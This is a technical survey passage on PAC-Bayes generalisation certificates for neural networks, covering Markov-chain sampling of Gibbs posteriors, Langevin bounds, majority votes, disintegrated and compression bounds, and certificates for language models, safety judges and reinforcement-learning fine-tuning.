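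Sampling error distorts these gaps. The published two-class figures imply about 3,000 draws for each posterior, but Gaussian draws take little compute, and 150,000 of them would have lowered the Gaussian certificate to about 14.7%. On full MNIST, the figures imply nearly 20,000 draws for the Gaussian and only about 1,600 for the Gibbs posterior. With the same training errors and KL values but no allowance for estimating the training error by sampling, the certificates would be 14.5% for the Gaussian and 9.2% for the Gibbs posterior on the two-class task, and 19.9% and 14.9% on full MNIST, a gap of about five points on both.

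Gradient descent found the Gaussian in this comparison in 150 passes through the data, and a better optimiser might find a better one. Fixing λ at 1 probably mattered little, since the best Gaussian certificates came from runs in which a trainable λ hardly moved. Ujváry and colleagues also discuss a theorem by Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin showing that the best Gaussian approximation concentrates around good solutions as fast as the Gibbs posterior does. The theorem covers binary linear classification and concerns the best Gaussian, which training may not reach.

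### What breaks when the draws come from a chain

The Chernoff bound needs independent draws from Q, which a Markov chain does not produce. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows any Q, including the distribution the chain has actually reached. But the thermodynamic formula gives the KL divergence only for Q\*. For any other Q, the KL divergence includes an extra term, KL(Q‖Q\*), which nobody can compute.

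Ujváry and colleagues tried three repairs. The simplest is thinning, which keeps only some of the draws and applies the Chernoff bound as if they were independent. They kept between 1,000 and 3,000 of the 19,800 draws, which left almost no correlation between them. Uncorrelated draws can still depend on each other, and thinning does not bring the chain closer to Q\*.

Another repair is to use a confidence interval for Markov chains, which adds a multiple of σ̂/√m to the average. Here σ̂ estimates the chain's long-run standard deviation, which accounts for the dependence between draws. The interval requires the average's variance to shrink like 1/m, its bias to shrink faster than 1/√m, and σ̂ to approach the true value. Even then, the stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many draws.

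The conservative repair drops thermodynamic integration and uses the Gaussian G to bound the divergence:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ βL̂(G) + KL(G‖P).

This follows from the identity for the Gibbs posterior if KL(Q‖Q\*) is at most KL(G‖Q\*) + βL̂(Q), which means the chain must not end up much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian is. The assumption is mild, but both divergences contain the unknown Z.

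| Task | Gaussian | Gibbs, thinning | Gibbs, asymptotic interval | Gibbs, conservative KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST | 16.4% | 10.8% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Full MNIST | 20.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |

The asymptotic interval gives much lower certificates mainly because it also lowers the estimate of the KL divergence. On the two-class task, the 7.0% certificate implies a KL/n of about 0.008, against 0.0195 with thinning. So more than half of the KL estimate in the thinned certificate is an allowance for sampling error at the various temperatures.

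That allowance was sometimes far too large. At λ = 1 the Gibbs posterior has the lowest possible sum of cross-entropy and KL/n, yet in four of the six experiments the thinned estimate of this sum was higher than the Gaussian's. Ujváry and colleagues also suspected that they had overestimated the divergence. Overestimating it makes the certificate looser but does not invalidate it.

The conservative figures fit the kl formula only if the average training error includes no sampling allowance. Adding the allowance from the thinned draws would raise them to about 13.6% and 21.7%, and the second is higher than the Gaussian's 20.7%.

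None of the repairs can establish that the chains have reached Q\*. A common diagnostic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, showed close agreement, but all four chains could have missed the same region. On full MNIST, some chains accepted fewer than 40% of their proposed steps, against a target of 65%, and smaller steps would have taken too long. Ujváry and colleagues concede that completely verifying the assumptions is impossible.

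### A bound that holds before the chain converges

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every moment, and the noise is stronger at higher temperatures. With weight decay that matches a Gaussian prior, its long-run distribution is the Gibbs posterior. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of whether the dynamics have converged to that distribution.

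Their argument applies to any Markov process that starts from the prior and leaves Q\* unchanged. Let Q_t be its distribution at time t. KL(Q_t‖Q\*) can never increase with time, a fact related to the second law of thermodynamics, so it is at most KL(P‖Q\*). Apply the identity for the Gibbs posterior once to Q_t and once to P, and Z cancels:

KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ β( L̂(P) − L̂(Q_t) ) ≤ βL̂(P).

The divergence is therefore at most β times the average loss of an untrained network. With probability at least 1−δ over the data, the gap between the Gibbs risk and the empirical Gibbs risk at any time t is at most

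√( (βL̂(P) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound does not depend on the number of weights or the training time. Earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics depended on the size of the gradients or grew exponentially with β. This bound grows with √β, so it is useful only if β is at most of the order of n.

Harel and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on MNIST with the digits merged into two classes. The table gives the training error plus their bound on the generalisation gap, except in the last column, which uses the same limit on the KL divergence in the kl inverse.

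| β/n | Training error | Test error | Risk bound, square-root formula | Risk bound, kl inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 28.3% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 40.9% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 52.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 61.9% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 86.2% | 78% |

Lowering the temperature improves the network but loosens the bound, so the network with the tightest bound performs worst. With hardly any noise, the test error was 2.3% and the bound was vacuous. The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The bounds are illustrative and not guaranteed to hold, because the theorem covers continuous motion and the experiments took discrete steps with small batches of data. Discrete steps have a slightly different long-run distribution, which is usually unknown.

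Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with its accept-or-reject step leaves Q\* unchanged, so the argument of Harel and colleagues applies to it. Many separate chains, each started from a fresh draw from the prior and stopped after the same number of steps, would give exactly independent draws from Q_t and so, in principle, a valid certificate without assuming convergence. But the certificate would be loose. If the untrained two-class network of Ujváry and colleagues had a cross-entropy near log 2, the limit on KL/n would be about 0.075 and the certificate about 18%, which is worse than the Gaussian's.

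Deciding whether to accept or reject a step takes a lot of computation because it requires the loss on the full training set. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, show that if the loss is computed on a small batch instead, the chain converges to a different distribution, which behaves statistically as if the data set were only as large as the batch. They propose a correction term that brings this distribution closer to the Gibbs posterior as n grows. Their guarantees describe how fast the error shrinks but do not give a numerical certificate.

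### Low temperatures

At a low enough temperature, a sampler can fit random labels too, so a limit such as βL̂(P), which is the same for true and random labels, has to be vacuous there. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, instead put the area under the curve of training loss against β into the PAC-Bayes bound. This area is smaller with true labels than with random ones, because the loss falls faster while the temperature is still high. Once the loss is near zero, increasing β adds little to the area, so the bound need not become vacuous when β exceeds n.

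For a process that has not converged, Maurer and colleagues sharpen the result of Harel and colleagues to

KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ r·βL̂(P) + (1−r)·( the integral of L̂(Q_γ) over γ from 0 to β ),

where r is KL(Q_t‖Q\*) divided by KL(P‖Q\*). It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the process converges. For continuous Langevin dynamics, under a technical condition with a constant α, r is at most exp(−2αt/β). Convergence therefore slows down at low temperatures, the more so because α itself gets worse as β grows.

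This formula does not yet give a certificate for a real network, because known convergence guarantees would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ for the smallest network tested, which has 392,500 weights. The experiments used 0.005 and 0.01. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the area. They train the same network on random labels, for which the true error in a two-class task is 50%, and find the smallest factor by which they must multiply the area to raise the bound to at least 50% at every temperature. They then multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor.

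With 8,000 training examples and β up to 64,000, the calibrated bounds stayed above but close to the test error on both MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. On the full ten-class MNIST, the bound was 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. The best data-free certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the same architectures were 31.55% and 21.65%.

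The calibrated bounds are not guaranteed, because the calibration assumes that the sampler's inaccuracy affects true and random labels in the same proportion, and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. If either assumption fails, the bounds can be too low. Maurer and colleagues support the first assumption only with a sketch for linear regression at low temperature. The calibration factors were 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so the calibrated bounds were lower than those from the uncorrected area.

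### An effective number of weights

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the risk of the exact Gibbs posterior without measuring a KL divergence. Their bound concerns the excess risk, which is the average risk under Q\* minus the lowest risk that any network in the class can achieve. With probability at least 1−δ, it is at most

2 / (nλ(1 − Kλ/2)) · ( ρ log n + log(2/δ) + C ).

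K describes how noisy the loss is, and C does not depend on n. The important quantity is ρ, the real log canonical threshold. It measures how quickly the prior probability of nearly optimal networks shrinks as the definition of "nearly optimal" becomes stricter. In a classical model with d parameters, ρ is d/2. A large network's weights can change in many directions without affecting its output, and these directions do not add to ρ. For ReLU networks, ρ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is.

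The temperature enters through λ, which must be small enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at λ = 1/K and grows without limit as λ approaches 0 or 2/K, though C also changes with λ.

The main text contains no numerical test, but a rough calculation shows that the bound is far from a certificate. For regression with squared loss, outputs between −1 and 1, and noise of variance 1, K is 36. At the best λ and with n = 60,000, the term ρ log n alone contributes 0.026 for each unit of ρ. If the smallest suitable network has 100 weights, the limit on ρ is 50 and the term contributes 1.3, while the excess risk cannot exceed 4. The constant C adds to this. Nobody knows how large the smallest network is for a real task such as MNIST, or whether a ReLU network can compute the true function at all.

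## What do the bounds say about a single network with fixed weights?

All the certificates so far cover Gibbs predictors, but in practice people train one network and keep its weights fixed.

Someone who draws one network from Q and keeps it still gets a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the network's risk has at most a 50% chance of being above 2·L(Q) and at most a 5% chance of being above 20·L(Q). With a certificate of 16%, the second bound is useless, because 20 times 16% is more than 100%.

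The bounds give no guarantee for the network at the mean of Q, which is the one most people would choose. A Gaussian gives any single weight vector probability zero, so the mean network can have any risk without changing L(Q). Suppose a network has one weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and mislabels every input when the weight is between −0.01 and 0.01 but makes no mistakes otherwise. The Gibbs risk is 0.8%, but the mean network is always wrong. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

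The mean network is usually more accurate than the Gibbs predictor. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the two, and an ensemble, using fully connected networks on ten-class MNIST. With a data-free prior, the test error was 9.21% for the Gibbs predictor, 5.58% for the mean network and 5.72% for the ensemble. Only the Gibbs predictor has a certificate. With a prior learned from half of the data, all three had test errors of about 2%. The noise in the weights was then too small to change many predictions, so the Gibbs certificate was probably a fair guide to the mean network's error, though not a guarantee.

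### The majority vote and the factor of two

The majority vote gives each input the label that has the largest total probability under Q. Its risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. To see why, take one example and let p be the probability that a network drawn from Q mislabels it. With two classes, the vote is wrong only if p is at least 1/2, and then 2p is at least 1. The vote's error on this example, which is 0 or 1, is therefore at most 2p. Averaging over all examples gives

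risk of the majority vote ≤ 2·L(Q).

The argument also works with more than two classes, because the correct label can lose the vote only if it has at most half of the probability. It also covers a vote among finitely many fresh draws, since by Markov's inequality the chance that at least half of them are wrong is at most 2p.

The vote can be worse than the Gibbs predictor. If 51% of the networks mislabel each of one tenth of the examples, and all the networks are right on the rest, the Gibbs risk is 5.1% and the vote's risk is 10%. A gap this large requires a bare majority of the networks to be wrong wherever the vote fails. If nearly all the networks are wrong there, the two risks are about equal. Germain and colleagues describe the opposite case, where slightly fewer than half of the networks are wrong on any given example. The Gibbs risk is then almost 50%, and doubling it gives a bound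 of almost 100% on the vote's risk, although the vote never errs. For the MNIST network with the data-free prior, doubling the certificate of 31.55% gives 63.1%, eleven times the ensemble's test error.

The factor of two is loose because L(Q) contains no information about whether the networks make the same mistakes. The C-bound adds this information. Let r be the Gibbs risk and d the probability that two networks drawn from Q disagree about a new input. For two classes and r below 1/2,

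risk of the majority vote ≤ 1 − (1−2r)² / (1−2d).

The proof replaces Markov's inequality with a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, which uses the variance of the vote's margin as well as its mean. At r = 10% and d = 15%, the C-bound is 8.6%, which is lower than the Gibbs risk itself. At d = 5% it is 28.9%, worse than the 20% from the factor of two. Germain and colleagues prove that the C-bound is no higher than the factor-of-two bound exactly when d is at least r. In their tests on votes among very simple classifiers trained by AdaBoost, the C-bound's value on test data was almost proportional to the vote's error, whereas the Gibbs risk showed no clear relation to it.

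The C-bound is less promising for networks with learned priors, because their draws rarely disagree. When d is close to zero, the C-bound is close to 4r. A certificate also needs a lower limit on d for unseen data, though estimating d does not require labels.

One can also apply the PAC-Bayes theorem directly to a vote among N draws. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues point out in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) that the KL penalty then grows in proportion to N. With ten draws and Dziugaite and Roy's KL divergence of 5,144, the bound would be about 61% even with no training errors.

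### A guarantee for one draw

Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds cover a single network W drawn once from Q and then kept. Catoni, and Blanchard and Fleuret, introduced them in 2007, and Rivasplata and colleagues gave a general version in 2020. In the kl form, with probability at least 1−δ over both the training examples and the draw of W,

kl( L̂(W) ‖ L(W) ) ≤ ( log( Q(W)/P(W) ) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

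The proof rewrites the quantity Z from the ordinary theorem as the average, over draws W from Q, of exp(n·kl(L̂(W)‖L(W))) · P(W)/Q(W). The mean of Z is still at most 2√n, so applying Markov's inequality to the data and the draw together gives the bound.

The bound needs no allowance for error from sampling networks, because one pass through the training set gives L̂(W) exactly. But it no longer holds for all posteriors at once, only for the Q produced by a training procedure fixed in advance, and for one draw W from that Q. Trying several posteriors, or redrawing W until the bound looks good, requires a union bound.

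The penalty log(Q(W)/P(W)) depends on which weights W are drawn. Its average is KL(Q‖P), so the bound is typically about as tight as the one for the Gibbs predictor. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the penalty varies by about √(2·KL(Q‖P)) from draw to draw, which is 100 when KL(Q‖P) is 5,000.

The randomness causes more trouble in training, because the gradient of the penalty contains the noise in the weights divided by σ². When σ is small, each step pushes the means in a largely random direction. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) replaces the penalty with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and depends only on the two distributions. For Gaussians with the same σ, this version is exactly twice the KL divergence. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10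 settings, with σ² = 0.00001, the bounds with the random penalty were about 69%, while the Rényi bound was 30.2% for networks with a test error of about 29%. The Rényi bound was the tightest of four disintegrated bounds in 20 of 24 settings.

These networks had learned priors and tiny divergences, so doubling the divergence barely loosened the bound. With a data-free prior, it would loosen the bound a lot. Dziugaite and Roy's network, for example, had a training error of 2.66%, 55,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5,144. Doubling that divergence raises the bound from 15.8% to 24.4%. This is only an illustration, since their posterior did not have the same σ for every weight.

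In one MNIST setting, Viallard and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.31% for a single network and an ordinary certificate of 3.63% for the Gibbs predictor. They attribute the difference to the sampling of weights, which is consistent with the results. They used only 400 draws, which gave an upper limit of 3.1% on a training error that averaged 0.92%. With the usual 150,000 draws, the Gibbs certificate would have been about 1.3%, the same as the bound for the single network. The disintegrated bound therefore saves computation here but is not tighter.

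Bastian and colleagues apply the same idea to majority votes. They build on a 2021 method by Zantedeschi and colleagues that takes a finite set of classifiers and randomises the weights of their votes. If these weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, the expected error with two classes can be calculated from a formula, without sampling. Bastian and colleagues draw the weights once and certify the resulting vote. To use classifiers trained on the data, they split the training set in two, train one set of classifiers on each half, and evaluate each set on the other half. The bound then applies to a weighted average of the two votes' risks, not to either risk alone.

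A disintegrated bound still applies to a network drawn at random from Q, not to the mean of Q. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) removes the need to add noise after training by using the random initial weights as the source of randomness. Its bounds hold with high probability over the training data and the initialisation.

### Bounds for the trained network itself

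For a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, the majority vote and the mean classifier make the same predictions, so the factor-of-two bound on the majority vote also applies to the mean classifier. Letarte and colleagues found a similar result for networks of sign units. The average output of a sign unit with Gaussian weights is a smooth S-shaped function of its input, known as erf, so a network built from these averages has fixed weights and a PAC-Bayes bound. But the network has to use erf, which is an unusual activation function.

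A more general method uses margins. In a two-class problem, the margin of an example is its label, −1 or +1, times the network's output, and the network errs if the margin is negative. Suppose that adding noise to the weights never changes the output by more than γ/2 on any input. If the original network errs on an example, every noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on it, and if any noisy copy has a margin below γ/2, the original has a margin below γ. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes how to apply the PAC-Bayes bound to the noisy copies, counting every margin below γ/2 as an error, and so bound the original network's error rate in terms of the share of training examples on which its own margin is below γ.

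A bound on a Gibbs predictor allows noise that changes some outputs a lot, provided that few labels change. For a bound on a single network with fixed weights, the noise must be too small to change the output much on any input. If P and Q have the same σ, reducing σ tenfold multiplies the KL divergence by 100. According to *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020), the resulting bounds grow in proportion to the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most that it can stretch its input. Twenty layers with norm two contribute a factor of about a million.

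Bounds of this kind are usually vacuous. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a related bound for ordinary trained networks, based on the size of the weights rather than on PAC-Bayes. It was about 300 million percent on MNIST and far higher on CIFAR-10. Another bound for unmodified networks, based on dividing the input space into regions, was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, about the error rate of guessing.

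### Certifying a stand-in

Bazinet and colleagues propose a way around this. They leave the real network f as it is and train a second predictor, a stand-in, that has a good certificate. If f errs on an input, then either the stand-in errs too or the two give different labels. For a Gibbs predictor as the stand-in, this means

L(f) ≤ L(Q) + D,

where D is the probability that f and a network drawn from Q disagree about a new input. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so D can be estimated from unlabelled examples that were not used in training. The method works for any architecture and any way of training f.

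Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of stand-in for two real networks, a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. The table compares Gibbs predictors that have learned priors with compressed networks, whose weights are fixed and don't need to be sampled. All the bounds hold with 99% probability.

| Data | Stand-in | Test error of stand-in | Bound for stand-in | Added for disagreement | Bound for real network |
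|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gibbs predictor | 0.82% | 2.28% | 2.55% | 4.83% |
| MNIST | Compressed network | 0.89% | 2.45% | 1.00% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gibbs predictor | 11.33% | 14.04% | 14.09% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network | 14.95% | 20.15% | 14.91% | 35.06% |

The bounds with Gibbs stand-ins are far below the error rate of random guessing, but they are nearly ten times the real network's test error on MNIST and nearly five times its test error on CIFAR-10.

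### How much of the gap comes from sampling weights?

When a Gibbs predictor is used in place of the fixed-weight network, its training error and its disagreement with that network are both averages over Q, so each needs its own sampling allowance. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the large disagreement terms partly to weight sampling and partly to the variability of the Gibbs predictor. They do not report how much weight sampling contributes, but we can estimate it roughly for MNIST.

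Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is at most about 0.82% + 0.50% = 1.32%. With 10,800 unlabelled images and an exact average over the weights, the disagreement term would be at most 1.7%, down from 2.55%. If the stand-in's training error equals its test error, the exact average would also lower its own bound from 2.28% to about 1.1%. The total would be at most 2.9%. So about two of the 4.3 percentage points between the certificate and the real network's test error come from sampling weights, and more draws would remove most of this.

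Sampling matters much less on CIFAR-10. The same calculation lowers the stand-in's bound only from 14.0% to about 12.8%, and the compressed network had an equally large disagreement term without any weight draws. The main problem is that the stand-in is a worse classifier than the real network. Where the stand-in is wrong and the real network is right, the mistake adds to both L(Q) and D. The stand-in's test error is 11.33% and the real network's is 5.84%, so the disagreement rate is at least 5.5%, and L(Q) + D would be at least 16.8% even with unlimited data and draws.

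The lowest bounds in the experiments, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, came from training stand-ins on a random part of the data and testing them on the rest. Each of these bounds is an ordinary test-set bound plus the disagreement term. If the images used to measure disagreement had labels, one could test the real network on them directly. At the error rates above, a Chernoff bound would then give about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The method is therefore useful mainly when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labelled ones are too scarce to set aside for testing.

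## Do the bounds reach large language models, and is sampling still needed?

PAC-Bayes bounds now apply to language models with billions of parameters, mostly without sampling the weights. They cover a single network with fixed weights, stored in so few bits that a posterior concentrated on it has a small KL divergence from the prior. Sampling is needed again when a model generates its answers randomly, because its accuracy is then an average over every text it could generate.

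### A posterior on one compressed network

For a posterior on a single network h, the KL divergence log(1/P(h)) was too large to give a useful bound in the earlier MNIST example. Compression makes it small by storing the network in few bits.

Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that gives every network its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. By Kraft's inequality, the values of 2^(−length), added up over all the strings, come to at most 1. So there is a prior that gives each network a probability of at least 2^(−length), and for a network stored in b bits

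KL(Q‖P) ≤ b · log 2.

Each bit a network takes up adds 0.69 to the divergence. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on the risk is 1.2% for a network that takes up 1,000 bits and 100% for one with 471,600 four-bit weights.

As with the disintegrated bounds, the certificate needs no δ′. But this bound holds for all the coded networks at once, so one can try many compressed versions and keep the best. The drawback is that every digit a point mass keeps adds to the bound's complexity term. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, concede that a random posterior might give tighter certificates. They avoid one because estimating its risk and later using it would take many extra runs of a large model.

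Wenda Zhou and colleagues applied the compression approach to image classifiers trained on ImageNet in 2019. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed it further in 2022, and in 2024 they extended it to language models, bounding their loss in predicting the next piece of text.

### Pretrained language models

Rounding the weights of a language model gives a code whose length is proportional to the number of weights, however little the model has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training run instead. They train two models side by side. The teacher learns from real text, and the student learns only from text that it could have generated itself. Each training step works as follows:

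1. The student generates a series of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator whose seed is part of the agreed procedure.
2. An encoder accepts one candidate, by a rule that gives the accepted batch the same distribution as text from the teacher.
3. The code records the position of that candidate in the series, and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed and the list of positions can repeat the training and get the same student, without the teacher or the real text. Recording a position takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher from the student. For example, if the student gives a sentence a probability of 1/4 and the teacher always writes that sentence, the divergence is 2 bits and the encoder searches about four candidates. The total length therefore depends on how much the teacher had to correct the student,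 not on the number of weights.

Qiu and colleagues never build the code, because a whole batch of text would require an astronomical number of candidates. A bound requires only that a short code exists, so they draw the student's training text directly from the teacher, which has the same effect, and add up the divergences. Each divergence is itself a sampling estimate, made from the batch on which the student trains. With more than 100,000 tokens (characters or pieces of words) per batch, they consider the estimate accurate and add no allowance for its error. They also leave out the random variation in the code's length, which they estimate at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

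The certificates are upper bounds on the average loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the models read one character at a time from an alphabet of 96. With two billion characters of training text, the bound fell from 1.51 for a model with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for one with 247 million. A loss of 1.38 corresponds to a typical probability of 25% for the correct character, compared with 1% for uniform guessing, which has a loss of 4.56.

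These bounds improve as the model grows, because larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's certificates mostly got worse. The effect also appeared on FineWeb, another collection of web text, with models of up to a billion parameters.

The bound depends on c, which is b · log 2 divided by the number of training tokens, leaving out a small confidence term. It equals the training loss plus c · log V, √(2c) and a term for the variability of the loss, where V is the number of possible tokens. With 50,257 possible tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio for pretraining, the first two added terms total about 2.0 for a code of four bits per weight. At one bit per weight, near the rate that Qiu and colleagues report, they total 0.6. Rounding to four bits had given the best earlier bounds for models trained at this ratio, and Qiu and colleagues'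 bounds are tighter even than those for an idealised four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy.

The guarantee covers the student, with its predictions slightly smoothed, but not the teacher. It bounds the average loss on a fresh next token after each passage of the training text, which is not quite the loss on new documents. The bound does reflect memorisation. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass.

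### Small updates to a frozen model

A code can be far shorter if the model already exists and needs only a small change, because the frozen model is then part of the agreed decoder and takes up no bits. Lamb and colleagues applied this to safety judges, which are language models that label prompts or chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five public judges from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each.

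The usual small update, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On the largest data set it took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and its certificates were vacuous in every test. A more compact update learns only a few numbers per layer, which multiply fixed random matrices. After training, each number can be rounded to a scale times −1, 0 or 1, and that choice takes two bits. The Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, so one number per layer takes 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all the layers, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. These counts leave out a few bits for the random seed, the choice of settings and the code's own length. With 792 examples and a training error of 15%, the bound would be about 65% for 576 bits and 34% for 80.

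The table gives the range over the five judges, with 95% confidence. Lamb and colleagues show that the formula they use gives the same value as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, apart from a small difference in the confidence term.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, shared-scale update | Certificate, shared-scale update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
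| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates were within two percentage points of the test error. The size of the judge made little difference to the certificate, which was 17.4% for the smallest judge and 16.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard model. But the updates with useful certificates were less accurate than ordinary LoRA on every data set.

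The best amount of rounding depends on the amount of data. Rounding to two bits raised the training error by 6.5 points on average, while rounding to four bits raised it by only 0.4. Using four bits instead of two for each of 32 numbers adds 0.056 to the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with 792 examples, but only 0.00015 with 300,567. Two bits therefore gave better certificates on the two small data sets, and four bits on the two large ones.

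Lamb and colleagues argue that certificates are most useful where labelled data are scarce, because they don't require setting examples aside for testing. But in their comparison, a test-set bound was tighter once they held out about 10% of the two small datasets, or 1% of Aegis. Egida also comes with 196 test examples. A Chernoff bound from those examples would be 21.1% for the Llama Guard judge with 8 billion parameters, whose certificate is 38.2%. For the same judge with ordinary LoRA, which has no useful certificate, the Chernoff bound would be 19.4%, even after correcting for the choice among six settings.

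The compressed object can also be a prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025) leave the model unchanged and search for the best instruction. Their prior is the probability that a language model gives to the instruction, so the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability. For detecting hate speech, the instruction "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of 17.4, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. The exact kl inverse would lower that bound to 37.0%. A longer instruction, optimised for accuracy alone, had a lower training error but a divergence of 83 and a bound of 95% with the same number of examples.

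### When the model writes at random

The judges above give one fixed answer to each input. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models that write their answers one random token at a time. A program checks each answer, and training rewards the correct ones. Even with fixed weights, a model's accuracy on one prompt is an average over all the texts it could write. With only 1,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, there would be 10³⁰⁰ texts.

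The average over texts is awkward to handle in a bound because the distribution of texts changes with the weights. Gumbel noise removes this dependence. Gumbel variables are random numbers of the form −log(−log U), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. If we add an independent Gumbel variable to each token's log-probability and choose the token with the largest sum, we pick each token with exactly its original probability.

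Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, whose logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. Adding noise of 0.1 and 1.2 gives −0.12 and −0.41, so the first token has the larger sum and is chosen. If new weights make both probabilities 0.5, the same noise gives −0.59 and 0.51, and the second token is chosen. The text is therefore a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, and the distribution of the noise does not depend on the weights. The reparameterised gradient uses the same idea for Gaussian weights.

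The error in the measured accuracy then has two parts. The prompt part is the difference between the accuracy on new prompts and the exact average accuracy on the n training prompts. The generation part arises because the exact average is unknown, and the estimate uses only k random texts for each prompt. For a model stored in b bits, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ,

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (b·log 2 + 2·log b + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

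The 1 in the first bracket is the prompt part, and 1/√k is the generation part.

To keep b small, they first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA, then train a student to imitate it using an update of only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, so the size of the teacher's update does not affect it. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with about 4 billion parameters. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the compact update without a teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

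The bounds on accuracy were 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below that of the fine-tuned students. The next table gives the deductions, calculated from the published code lengths and sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Bits | Prompt part | Generation part | Subsampling | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 points |
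| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 points |

### The cost of a subsample

The bound includes a subsampling term because measuring the accuracy on every training prompt would take too long. At 64 texts per prompt, the mathematics task alone would need 29 million texts. Zhu and colleagues instead generate 64 texts for each of 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the accuracy on this subsample exceeds the accuracy on all the training prompts by more than √(log(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)), or 2.2 percentage points, with probability at most δ/3. The term contains no code length because they draw the subsample after the model is final.

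The same reasoning should apply to the generation part, yet that part includes the code length because the proof uses a union bound over all possible models for the noise as well as for the prompts. This would be necessary if someone chose the model after seeing the noise. But the texts for the certificate can be generated after training, like the weight draws for a Gibbs predictor. Zhu and colleagues use this fact in a theorem about prompts from a different domain, where the model is fixed beforehand and no code length appears.

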